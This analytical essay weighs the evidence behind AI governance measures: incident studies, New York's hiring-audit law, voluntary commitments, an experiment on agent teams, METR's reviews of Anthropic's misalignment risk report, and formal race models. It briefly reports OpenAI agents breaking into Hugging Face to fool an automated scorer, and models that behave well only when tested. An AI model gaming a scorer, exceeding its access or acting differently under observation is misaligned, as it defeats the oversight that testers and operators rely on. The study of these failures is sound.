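Engineers who run cloud services use "incident" to mean a fault that needs a response, such as a slow or unavailable service. Many of these faults would not count as AI incidents in a public database. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024. They found hundreds of thousands of incidents involving generative AI services and collected the same number from other cloud services for comparison. Company policy prevented them from publishing exact counts.

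| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Average time to contain an incident (arbitrary units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Automated monitors reported the remaining incidents. Chen and colleagues attribute the monitors' weaker performance on generative AI partly to the immaturity of the services, 45.9% of which were still in development or preview. Engineers had also adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. A monitor that checks whether a service has responded can easily miss a nonsensical response, so users often reported bad answers themselves.

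To study causes, Chen and colleagues selected severe incidents that had a detailed root-cause analysis. Infrastructure caused 27.2% of these, configuration 24.5%, bugs in code 21.5%, customer misuse 14.1% and operator error 12.7%. The same symptom could have several causes. Worn-out processors, for example, sometimes made a model produce gibberish, and a researcher working from news reports might well blame that on the model's development.

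The records also show that engineers changed code in only 7.6% of the severe incidents, although bugs caused about three times that share. This is because reversing a recent update or finding a temporary workaround is quicker. A rule requiring a permanent fix before a service could resume might therefore lengthen many outages.

The 38.3% figure supports Sidhu and colleagues' claim that automated detection is not enough. But it doesn't measure the share of incidents that monitors miss, because the records omit incidents that nobody noticed, and in some cases a person may have reported a fault before the monitor did. Removing false alarms raises the human share only to about 39%.

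The figure also covers more than harmful outputs. Among the severe incidents, 85.5% involved poor performance or failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved invalid answers or faulty content filters. People probably report a larger share of bad answers than of outages, but Chen and colleagues give no separate figure. The data also end in February 2024, and both the services and their monitors have probably matured since then.

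The most defensible requirement for guidance is a way for users and staff to report problems, with someone responsible for passing those reports on. Engineers had to reassign 14.3% of the incidents that people reported, compared with 9.3% of those that monitors detected. Making monitors more sensitive is less clearly an improvement. One of Microsoft's monitors raises an alert when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. A lower threshold would catch more faults but also add to a false-alarm rate already nearly three times that of other services.

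Chen and colleagues also found that engineers resolved incidents faster when they had a troubleshooting guide, and concluded that guides speed up the work. That is plausible, but engineers are more likely to have written guides for familiar problems that were easier to solve anyway.

### Which cases get written, and by whom

Organisations usually decide whether outsiders can study them. Lighthouse Reports had fought for over a year to get similar material in other investigations, but Amsterdam complied with its request immediately. The journalists soon saw that this was because the city had gone to great lengths to build a fair and transparent system. Amsterdam's willingness to share its files was therefore linked to the quality of its work, and a collection of such cases would make public bodies look more careful than they are.

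Partnership on AI reduced this problem by requiring every supporter to contribute, but supporters had joined voluntarily and could choose what to write about. Some described a difficult decision in detail, while others described their general policies. In Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?*, Partnership on AI explains that it wanted an "illustrative" balance of builders, creators and distributors. Choosing supporters this way is good for finding different kinds of problem, but it can't show how common each one is.

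Authors often assess their own organisation, too. Several of the researchers who studied Microsoft's incidents worked there, and Chen and Yan did the work as interns. The researchers published some unflattering figures, which counts in their favour, but outsiders can't check the records. They also coded the severe incidents in several rounds and kept the round in which the coders agreed most, so their agreement scores of around 0.9 are probably somewhat inflated.

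Giving outside researchers access is the most direct remedy. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) independently audits an AI system in use at a public employment agency. It uses five years of real decisions to look for disparities between groups at each stage of recruitment and over time, which avoids relying on the agency's own account or on a few months that may have been unusual. Where privacy law rules out sharing records, Amsterdam's arrangement is a reasonable second choice, though it would be stronger if an independent body ran the tests.

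Choosing cases before anybody knows how they will turn out would stop organisations from writing up only their successes, although they could still play down their failures. A regulator could select deployments at random from a register, or a company could commit to writing up its next five. Choosing in advance would also make it easier to cover different settings. Microsoft's experience may be a poor guide for a small company with no engineers on call, and studying more of Microsoft's services wouldn't change that.

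Publishing the results of stopped projects would cost less than either remedy. Amsterdam's council heard why the pilot ended, and journalists later obtained the data, but the public register gives no pilot results and no reason for stopping. Its entry for Smart Check, updated in September 2025, nearly two years after Groot Wassink's decision, marks the algorithm as "out of use" but still states that the model is better than a member of staff at judging which applications to investigate. An official in another city who read the entry could reasonably conclude that the idea had worked.

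## Do governance measures work when they are tested?

Amsterdam tested Smart Check on real applications before relying on it, and abandoned it because of the results. Governments and companies seldom test their own rules this way. When they say that an audit requirement or a safety commitment works, they may mean that somebody adopted it, that people followed it, or that it changed outcomes. Evidence that supports one of these claims may not support the others.

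Suppose a city passes a law requiring employers to commission bias audits of their hiring software and publish the results. The city presumably wants less discrimination, but that might not happen even if every employer complied, because nobody has to act on the results. Discrimination might also fall without the law, if software companies were already fixing their products.

### What each study design can show

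Researchers study a measure in four main ways. The table lists them from the weakest to the strongest evidence that the measure changed an outcome.

| Design | What researchers do | What they can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance count | Check how many organisations did what the measure requires | Whether people followed it | Says nothing about outcomes |
| Before and after | Measure the outcome before and after the measure starts | Whether the outcome changed | Something else may have caused the change |
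| Comparison group | Compare that change with the change in similar organisations without the measure | Whether the outcome changed more where the measure applied | The groups may differ in other ways |
| Experiment | Assign the measure at random, or hold everything else constant | Whether the measure caused the change | The setting may be unlike real use |

This ranking applies only to questions of cause and effect. A careful count is more useful than an experiment for learning whether employers obey a law. A stronger design also needs enough data, and the before-and-after estimates for deepfake policies showed so little because they didn't have enough.

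### New York's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses such software must have it independently audited every year, post the results online and notify applicants.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which the software selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it selected 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women would be 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

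For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits and notices on employers' websites in October and November 2023. They searched as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer.

| Employers | Number checked | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
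| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

About 5% of the employers had posted an audit and 3% a notice, and only 11 employers had posted both. It would be easy to conclude that 95% were breaking the law, but the researchers give seven possible reasons for a missing document:

- The employer doesn't use hiring software of this kind.
- It uses the software but hasn't heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law doesn't cover its software.
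- It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one.
- It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it.
- It sends the notice to applicants by email or post.
- It has published the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of these are breaches and others are legal, and an outsider can't tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had visibly complied but couldn't calculate a rate of non-compliance, because they didn't know how many employers the law covered.

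The law's definition makes this worse because it covers software only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. That is the clearest change in hiring practice in the study, but we don't know whether applicants were better off, since nobody audits the decisions people now make in place of the software.

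Even 5% is probably too high for employers in general, because the researchers added employers from a pilot study to the list they sampled from, and they had already found audits from 14 of them. They picked 391 of the 511 employers on the list at random, which would normally include about 11 of those 14. Some of those 14 may have been on the list even without the pilot, since it consisted mainly of employers that hired Cornell graduates.

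Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, which looked reassuring, but employers could choose what to publish. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said many hiring tools, perhaps most, fell below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

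Employers have a financial reason to behave this way. The researchers calculated that failing to comply could cost at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a bad ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. They concluded that nobody could tell whether the law was reducing discrimination or increasing it. The study is a good count of the compliance that the public can see, and its most useful finding is that the law makes a better count impossible.

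The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper summarises the results in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

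Those 17 are potential breaches, and one company may account for several, so they don't mean that more than half of the companies broke the law. They do show how much a compliance count can depend on who is counting. The hotline finding also helps explain why *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints when it was published. Without that finding, a city official might have taken the lack of complaints as a sign that employers were complying.

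According to DLA Piper, the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints, written procedures and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software. These changes should make it easier to check whether employers follow the law, but the Comptroller's audit provides no evidence on whether stricter enforcement would make hiring fairer.

### Scoring companies on their promises

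Voluntary commitments are even harder to check, because no regulator has to enforce them. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders try to make its models misbehave. A company earned a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

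The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%, though Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17% across three indicators, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company could guard its weights well but say little about it, partly to avoid helping thieves, and some of the signatories hardly develop models at all. I would therefore treat the low score as strong evidence of poor disclosure but only weak evidence of poor security.

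Wang and colleagues also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and companies that signed early tended to score higher. These are nearly the same finding, because the Forum's six members were among the first seven companies to sign. The members also include some of the largest developers, which have more staff to write public documents. The scores can't show whether joining the Forum or signing early made any difference.

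The scores can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because nobody had scored the same companies before July 2023 and the study did not include companies that hadn't signed. A company that already tested its models could have earned points for testing without changing anything. The first version of the commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then released, so a company with weaker models could argue that nothing it built was in scope. Employers in New York could similarly decide that a rule did not apply to them.

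The researchers recommend that future commitments state what counts as fulfilment. They also recommend that companies report publicly, perhaps after six months, on what they have done, and especially on what they changed because of a commitment. Such reports would at least address whether commitments change what companies do, although outsiders would still need some way to check them.

### Naming companies in public

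An older study had a comparison group, although an incomplete one. In early 2018, the Gender Shades audit publicly named Microsoft, IBM and Megvii for selling software that guessed people's gender from photographs and made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies' software in August 2018 and also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

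| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 22.5% |

Within seven months, all three named companies had released new versions that made far fewer errors. This is better evidence of an effect than anything in the New York or White House studies, because it measures how the software behaved rather than what companies published.

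The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it seems, because their software wasn't tested earlier and we can't tell how much it improved over the same months. Before the audit named Microsoft, its software was already slightly more accurate than Kairos's was afterwards, so a difference between the companies in August may not be the result of naming. The speed and size of the named companies' improvements are more persuasive, but they only compare the software before and after the audit.

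The second test also used the same photographs as the first, so a company could have improved its score on those without improving as much on other faces. Even a real gain in accuracy may not reduce harm, because harm depends on what customers use the software for.

### An experiment on teams of AI agents

Organisations made up of AI agents are much easier to experiment on, because researchers can repeat the same job dozens of times and change one rule at a time. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) did this with five of Anthropic's Claude models to learn why a team of agents sometimes makes less safe decisions than a single agent running on the same model, and which rules would help.

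In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so each additional treatment raised the average across the 100 test patients by $35. The budget allowed for 14 treatments, but 28 patients had sepsis, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

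The single agent did the whole job, while in the team a manager divided the work among eight coders who could not message each other. The team's software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers then changed how the team worked, with about 30 runs for each arrangement and model.

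| Change to the team | Effect on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| A group chat for all the agents | Partial improvement with two models |
| A reviewer must approve each piece of work | No reliable improvement |
| The reviewer must also look for safety problems | No reliable improvement |
| Every coder is responsible for the safety of the whole system | No reliable improvement |
| Coders must report safety concerns to the manager | No reliable improvement |
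| One coder is the safety lead and may change any file | Improvement with three models, uneven with two |
| The manager writes a safety specification before dividing the work | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
| A safety lead and a safety specification together | Reliable return to about the single agent's level |

Srinivasan and colleagues describe both the lead and the specification as effective in their abstract, but in their detailed results only the combination worked reliably. Making every coder responsible for safety failed, while giving one coder both responsibility and authority often succeeded.

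Single agents scored an average of 24.1 percentage points higher than teams across all five models, probably because of diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete system, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. After the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the gap fell to 3.9 points, so the behaviours accounted for 84% of it. The same adjustment hardly changed the benefit of the safety specification, which fell from 15.2 to 14.4 points. The specification probably worked by making agents more cautious, which would explain why adding it to a safety lead helped.

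The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the combination works. The researchers controlled how each team worked, but not whether its agents tested the system or detected harm. The model that read the transcripts also had information about how each run ended. It had to quote evidence for each judgment, but the information that patients had gone untreated could still have influenced what it counted as an attempt to fix the problem.

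A second task, building a news recommender, produced a similar ranking of the changes. The combination brought teams to within a few points of the single agent with every model except Opus 4.6, where a gap of 8 points remained. However, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap with only one model. The goals were also stranger than in the sepsis task. Agents had to recommend 50 of 90 articles with no more than 5% misinformation, but half the articles were misinformation, so even the best possible list would have contained about 10%. In a third set of tests, on consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the Opus 4.1 team's ethics score above the single agent's, and adding a safety specification raised it further.

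For a company that runs teams of agents, this is good evidence for trying the combination and then testing it on the company's own work. The gap varied so much between models and tasks that the company can't assume it will get the same result. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on sepsis and, at 3 points, the smallest on news. The study also uses the single agent's choices as its target without establishing that they struck the right balance between patients and money. All the models came from one company, and nobody tested the rules on a team of people.

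### Low risk does not show that safeguards work

Outside an experiment, a good outcome may have little to do with the safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gave several separate reasons for thinking that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. These included that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

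METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk had been low in July as their best guess, but thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

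If a model can't cause catastrophic harm, the absence of a catastrophe doesn't test the monitoring around it. This matters to anyone who wants to copy Anthropic's safeguards, because the same safeguards might fail with a more capable model that could cause such harm.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

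In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research. This time METR had extensive private data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so we can't attribute the sharper finding to better access, but that threshold would have been difficult to check from the public report alone.

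Outside reviews like these can change what a company writes. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) published an updated review and expected the company to revise its public text. Someone would have to measure separately whether they also change how a company trains or monitors its models.

METR at least explained what access it had and what control Anthropic had over the text, which many evaluators don't do. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 reports on tests of advanced AI models, published between 2023 and 2025, on how fully they described the circumstances of the test. Thirteen gave no information about the evaluators' access and resources, and 17 gave none about how the evaluators were chosen or paid. The scores measure reporting, not the quality of the tests, but readers can't judge how much to trust a clean result if they don't know what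 the evaluators could see.

### Why outcome studies are rare

Most writing on AI governance does not test measures. Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Effective AI Governance*, searched two academic libraries for reviews of the subject, found 55 articles and kept nine. Only some of the nine described concrete mechanisms for organisations, such as audit procedures or ethics committees. The researchers call for more empirical validation. They report that the literature describes AI governance committees as an effective practice, but they give no measurement of what a committee changed, so "effective" here seems to mean that many authors recommend committees.

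This is good evidence that literature reviews give little help to someone looking for tested measures. It is weaker evidence about how many tests exist, because one person did the screening and the search terms, "AI governance" and "AI compliance", could miss work on hiring software or face analysis.

One practical reason for the shortage is that researchers often have no baseline, because nobody measured the outcome until a rule required it. Before Local Law 144, for example, New York's employers had no general duty to publish impact ratios for their software, so there are no earlier figures to compare with the new ones.

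Organisations also tend to adopt several measures at once. Companies signed all eight White House commitments together, and OpenAI planned several changes after the Hugging Face incident. That may be sensible after a serious failure, but if the next year goes well, nobody will know which change helped.

AI systems also change quickly, so a two-year study of a safeguard may end after the company has withdrawn the model. Researchers can reduce this problem by repeating a short test on each new model. Srinivasan and colleagues did this with five models, but the results differed so much that an average would have been a poor guide to the next model.

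The companies that hold the data may also prefer not to know whether governance measures work. *Null Compliance* cites research in other industries showing that firms avoid collecting information that could expose them to legal risk, and are more willing to share data when they expect a favourable result. Air quality studies even found false data from regulated firms and their outside auditors. The measures that outsiders can evaluate may therefore be the ones that work best.

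Measures meant to prevent catastrophic harm are also hard to test, because there are no catastrophic outcomes to count. Researchers have to study intermediate results instead, such as whether monitors catch deliberately planted failures, and then argue that these results predict performance in a real emergency.

### What a staggered rollout or random inspections could show

Governments could solve some of these problems by staggering a rule's rollout, so that everybody eventually has to comply but some start earlier than others. If officials choose the order at random, those still waiting form a comparison group.

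New York could have done this with its hiring law. Suppose it had required half of the employers to publish audits in the first year and the other half to start a year later, while collecting confidential figures from both. With invented numbers, the average impact ratio for women might have changed like this:

| Group | At the start | After one year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing audits | 0.74 | 0.82 | +0.08 |
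| Still waiting | 0.75 | 0.79 | +0.04 |

The estimated effect of publication is 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04. A simple before-and-after study would have put the law's effect at 0.08, twice as high. Officials could check the result when the second group began to publish, since its ratios should then improve faster too.

Most employers lease their software, so a supplier that fixed a product for employers in one group might also improve it for the other. That would shrink the difference between the groups and hide some of the law's effect. Randomising by supplier would be better because all the employers using a given product would start together, but the city would need enough suppliers for a fair comparison.

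Applicants to the second group of employers would wait another year for protection, but New York postponed the law for all employers twice while it wrote the rules. If half of the employers had started on time, more applicants would have had protection during the delay, and the city would have had a comparison group.

Random inspections could measure the rate of non-compliance, which the Cornell students could not determine. Officials would choose employers by lottery, whether or not anybody had complained, and find out what software each one used and how. If they inspected 200 employers and found that 80 used software covered by the law and 60 of those had no audit, the estimated rate of non-compliance would be 75%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Inspectors could also check whether the impact ratios in unpublished audits were worse than those in published ones.

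Officials could test whether inspections improve behaviour by inspecting one randomly chosen group now, leaving another alone, and inspecting both a year later. If the first group then had fewer breaches than the second, the earlier inspections would be the likely reason. *Null Compliance* found that Local Law 144 gave the department no authority to investigate on its own initiative, so the city would need new powers to do this properly.

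## How does this evidence differ from guidance derived from formal or academic models?

Researchers can use a formal model to assess a rule before anyone adopts it, whereas New York could run such an experiment only by passing a law and waiting a year for results. The researchers start with assumptions about who is involved, what those people want and what they know. They use mathematics or simulation to work out what would follow, then recommend changing whatever makes the outcome worse. If the derivation is correct, the quality of the advice depends on the assumptions.

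### A race to build powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model is simple enough to work through in full.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is large, capability usually determines which team wins, so a team gains little by lowering its safety level.

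A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In the simplest version, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Suppose all n teams choose the same safety level s, and one considers lowering it by a tiny amount, ε.

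- **The gain:** its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se. The expected gain is therefore εse/µ.
- **The loss:** it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now less safe by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

At equilibrium the two are equal:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

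Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when µ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take chances, and a leader that knows a rival is close has more reason to skimp on safety. According to the abstract, the danger keeps growing as teams learn more, but the formulas don't always give that result. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both capabilities, though it is still lowest when neither team knows either one.

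Adding teams usually raises the risk too, with one exception. When teams know only their own capability (with µ = 5 and e = 0.5), going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Armstrong and colleagues base their advice on these results. They suggest building trust between teams, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims, merging projects, and favouring lines of research in which recklessness brings little advantage. They recommend sharing more information when µ and enmity are low and keeping more of it secret when either is higher, though they admit that secrecy can undermine trust. The only information in the model is about capability, so the result is not an argument against publishing incident reports or safety practices.

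Researchers could use incidents to test some of the model's assumptions. OpenAI executives' reported insistence on quick testing fits the assumption that companies trade safety for speed, but an investigator would need documents from before and after a competitor's release to show that rivals caused the hurry. The model also leaves out failures short of catastrophe, because its race ends when the first powerful AI either succeeds or causes a disaster. Uber and OpenAI both had serious failures of this kind and changed their practices afterwards, so a model that included such warnings might give a different estimate of the risk.

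No incident so far can test the assumption that the first very powerful AI will decide the race. Enmity between competitors is also hard to observe. The exact one-for-one trade-off between safety and capability is assumed for mathematical convenience, and the best way to check that assumption is to change it and see whether the advice still holds.

### Assessing a delay before its effects exist

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a much more detailed model of how AI could speed up its own development. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company was delaying the training of its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The next day, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) published the group's estimate that the delay, which was at least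 six weeks, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The estimate is probably so low because Anthropic delayed only pretraining, the long first stage of training, and continued its other research. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

Anthropic had also committed to trying a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for AI research. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The shorter wait has the larger effect, presumably because it repeats with every new model. That ranking is more useful than the exact number of days to someone choosing between the two measures.

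Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep using the best AI model already in use, which would be only slightly behind. Their work shows that outsiders can check and reuse the original model within days, but it isn't independent evidence that the model is right.

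No study of outcomes could have produced an estimate by 1 December. Even years from now, nobody will be able to observe when Anthropic would have reached those capabilities without the delay. The figure also covers only postponement. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to improve its safeguards, the benefit could be much larger than two or three days' delay suggests. Someone would have to assess that benefit separately.

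### What a record without failures can show

Models are also attractive when a failure is too rare to observe. Suppose an AI agent fails with probability p each time it runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, we look for the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

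n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (2010) derives it the same way. It has been used in medicine for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might otherwise assume a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

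If an agent completes 1,000 runs without deleting an important file, we can be 95% confident that it deletes one in at most 0.3% of runs. A company that runs the agent a million times a day could still have 3,000 such failures each day. Lowering that limit to one in ten million would take 30 million runs without a deletion.

A clean record is good evidence against common failures, but rare ones can easily go undetected. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how often an unsafe model would pass a test of 520 harmful prompts without giving a single harmful answer. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time would pass only 0.5% of the time, but one that gives them 0.1% of the time would pass 59% of the time.

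The bound also assumes that someone would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. If monitors catch only a tenth of an agent's failures, 1,000 runs with none recorded give a bound of about 3%, ten times higher than if they caught every failure. An incident database with no entries for a product gives no bound without figures for how much the product is used and how likely people are to report its failures.

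According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, the rule requires independent events with a constant probability. AI systems often break both conditions. If a developer updates the agent after 600 of its 1,000 runs, only the last 400 apply to the current version, and the bound rises to 0.75%. Counting the earlier runs means assuming that the update made nothing worse, but updates can cause problems, as when OpenAI's update made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

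Test prompts are often variations on a few templates, so they aren't independent either. Kaur gives an example with 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between the answers. By that calculation, 520 prompts would carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the bound would rise from about 0.6% to roughly 2%.

More test runs don't help if the model behaves well only when it is being tested, because it could pass 30 million tests and still be dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

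### Risks people expected and harms that occurred

Academic guidance can also draw on non-mathematical work, such as lists of risks that researchers foresee. Guidance writers can use these lists to decide what to cover. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared recorded incidents with the risks that developers and researchers had named.

In July 2024, they collected 461,181 model cards, the documents that describe AI models on Hugging Face, to study developers' views. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had not filled in the details the template requested. Only 9,668 cards contained usable information, with 37,401 mentions of risks. To study researchers' views, they used the MIT AI Risk Repository, which held 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks. They compared both with the 869 incidents in the AI Incident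 Database as of January 2025.

A language model sorted the developers' risks and the incidents into seven categories, and the repository already had labels from human coders. These are the five categories for which Rao and colleagues report figures from all three sources:

| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
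| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The other two categories, technical failures and discrimination or toxic content, made up 81% of developers' mentions but 51% of incidents. Developers largely missed malicious use, especially fraud and manipulation, and paid little attention to privacy. Misinformation's share of researchers' attention was less than half its share of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook harms that depend on how people behave.

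The evidence is much stronger for developers than for researchers. The researchers' shortfall on malicious use is only five percentage points, and the difference in coders could explain part of it. When Rao and colleagues tested the language model on the repository, 32 risks (about 3% of the total) that human coders had put elsewhere were assigned by the model to malicious use. The developers' percentages also partly reflect which model cards other developers copied most, because about 96% of the risk sections were exact copies and the analysis counted them.

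A list of risks doesn't forecast how often each will occur. Researchers may devote 18% of their entries to socioeconomic and environmental harm because they consider it serious, not because they expect it to cause 18% of incidents. Rao and colleagues regard this emphasis as forward-looking, since such harms develop slowly and seldom make the news. Sidhu and colleagues list the mismatch between categories of future risk and records of past incidents as an unsolved problem.

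*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) made a similar comparison with 874 incidents, but two people coded each one, using categories derived from the study's research on developers' concerns. These categories make it easy to see which concerns came true. The broader categories Rao and colleagues used are better suited to finding harms that no developer had thought of.

The incident record also had a large gap. In January 2025, AI systems pursuing their own goals accounted for less than 1% of incidents, so anyone who set priorities by counting incidents would have ranked that risk near the bottom. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to fool an automated scorer.

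Companies don't necessarily revise their expectations after an incident. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, 1,049 involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed to investors beforehand. In only 99 of those cases did the company disclose the risk in its next regular filing. Some companies may have judged the risk unimportant to shareholders, but these figures give little reason to expect that companies will automatically update their lists of risks after an incident.

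### How the two kinds of evidence compare

| | Empirical evidence | Formal models |
|---|---|---|
| Unprecedented events | Little direct evidence | Can explore them, if the assumptions hold |
| Causes | Investigators can find them if good records exist | Show what an assumed cause would lead to |
| What would have happened otherwise | Needs a comparison group or an experiment | Easy to calculate but hard to check |
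| Assumptions | Often hidden in what people record and how they code it | Usually stated, though a large model may have too many to examine |
| Refutation | One case can refute a broad claim | Hard, unless the model gives a measurable prediction |

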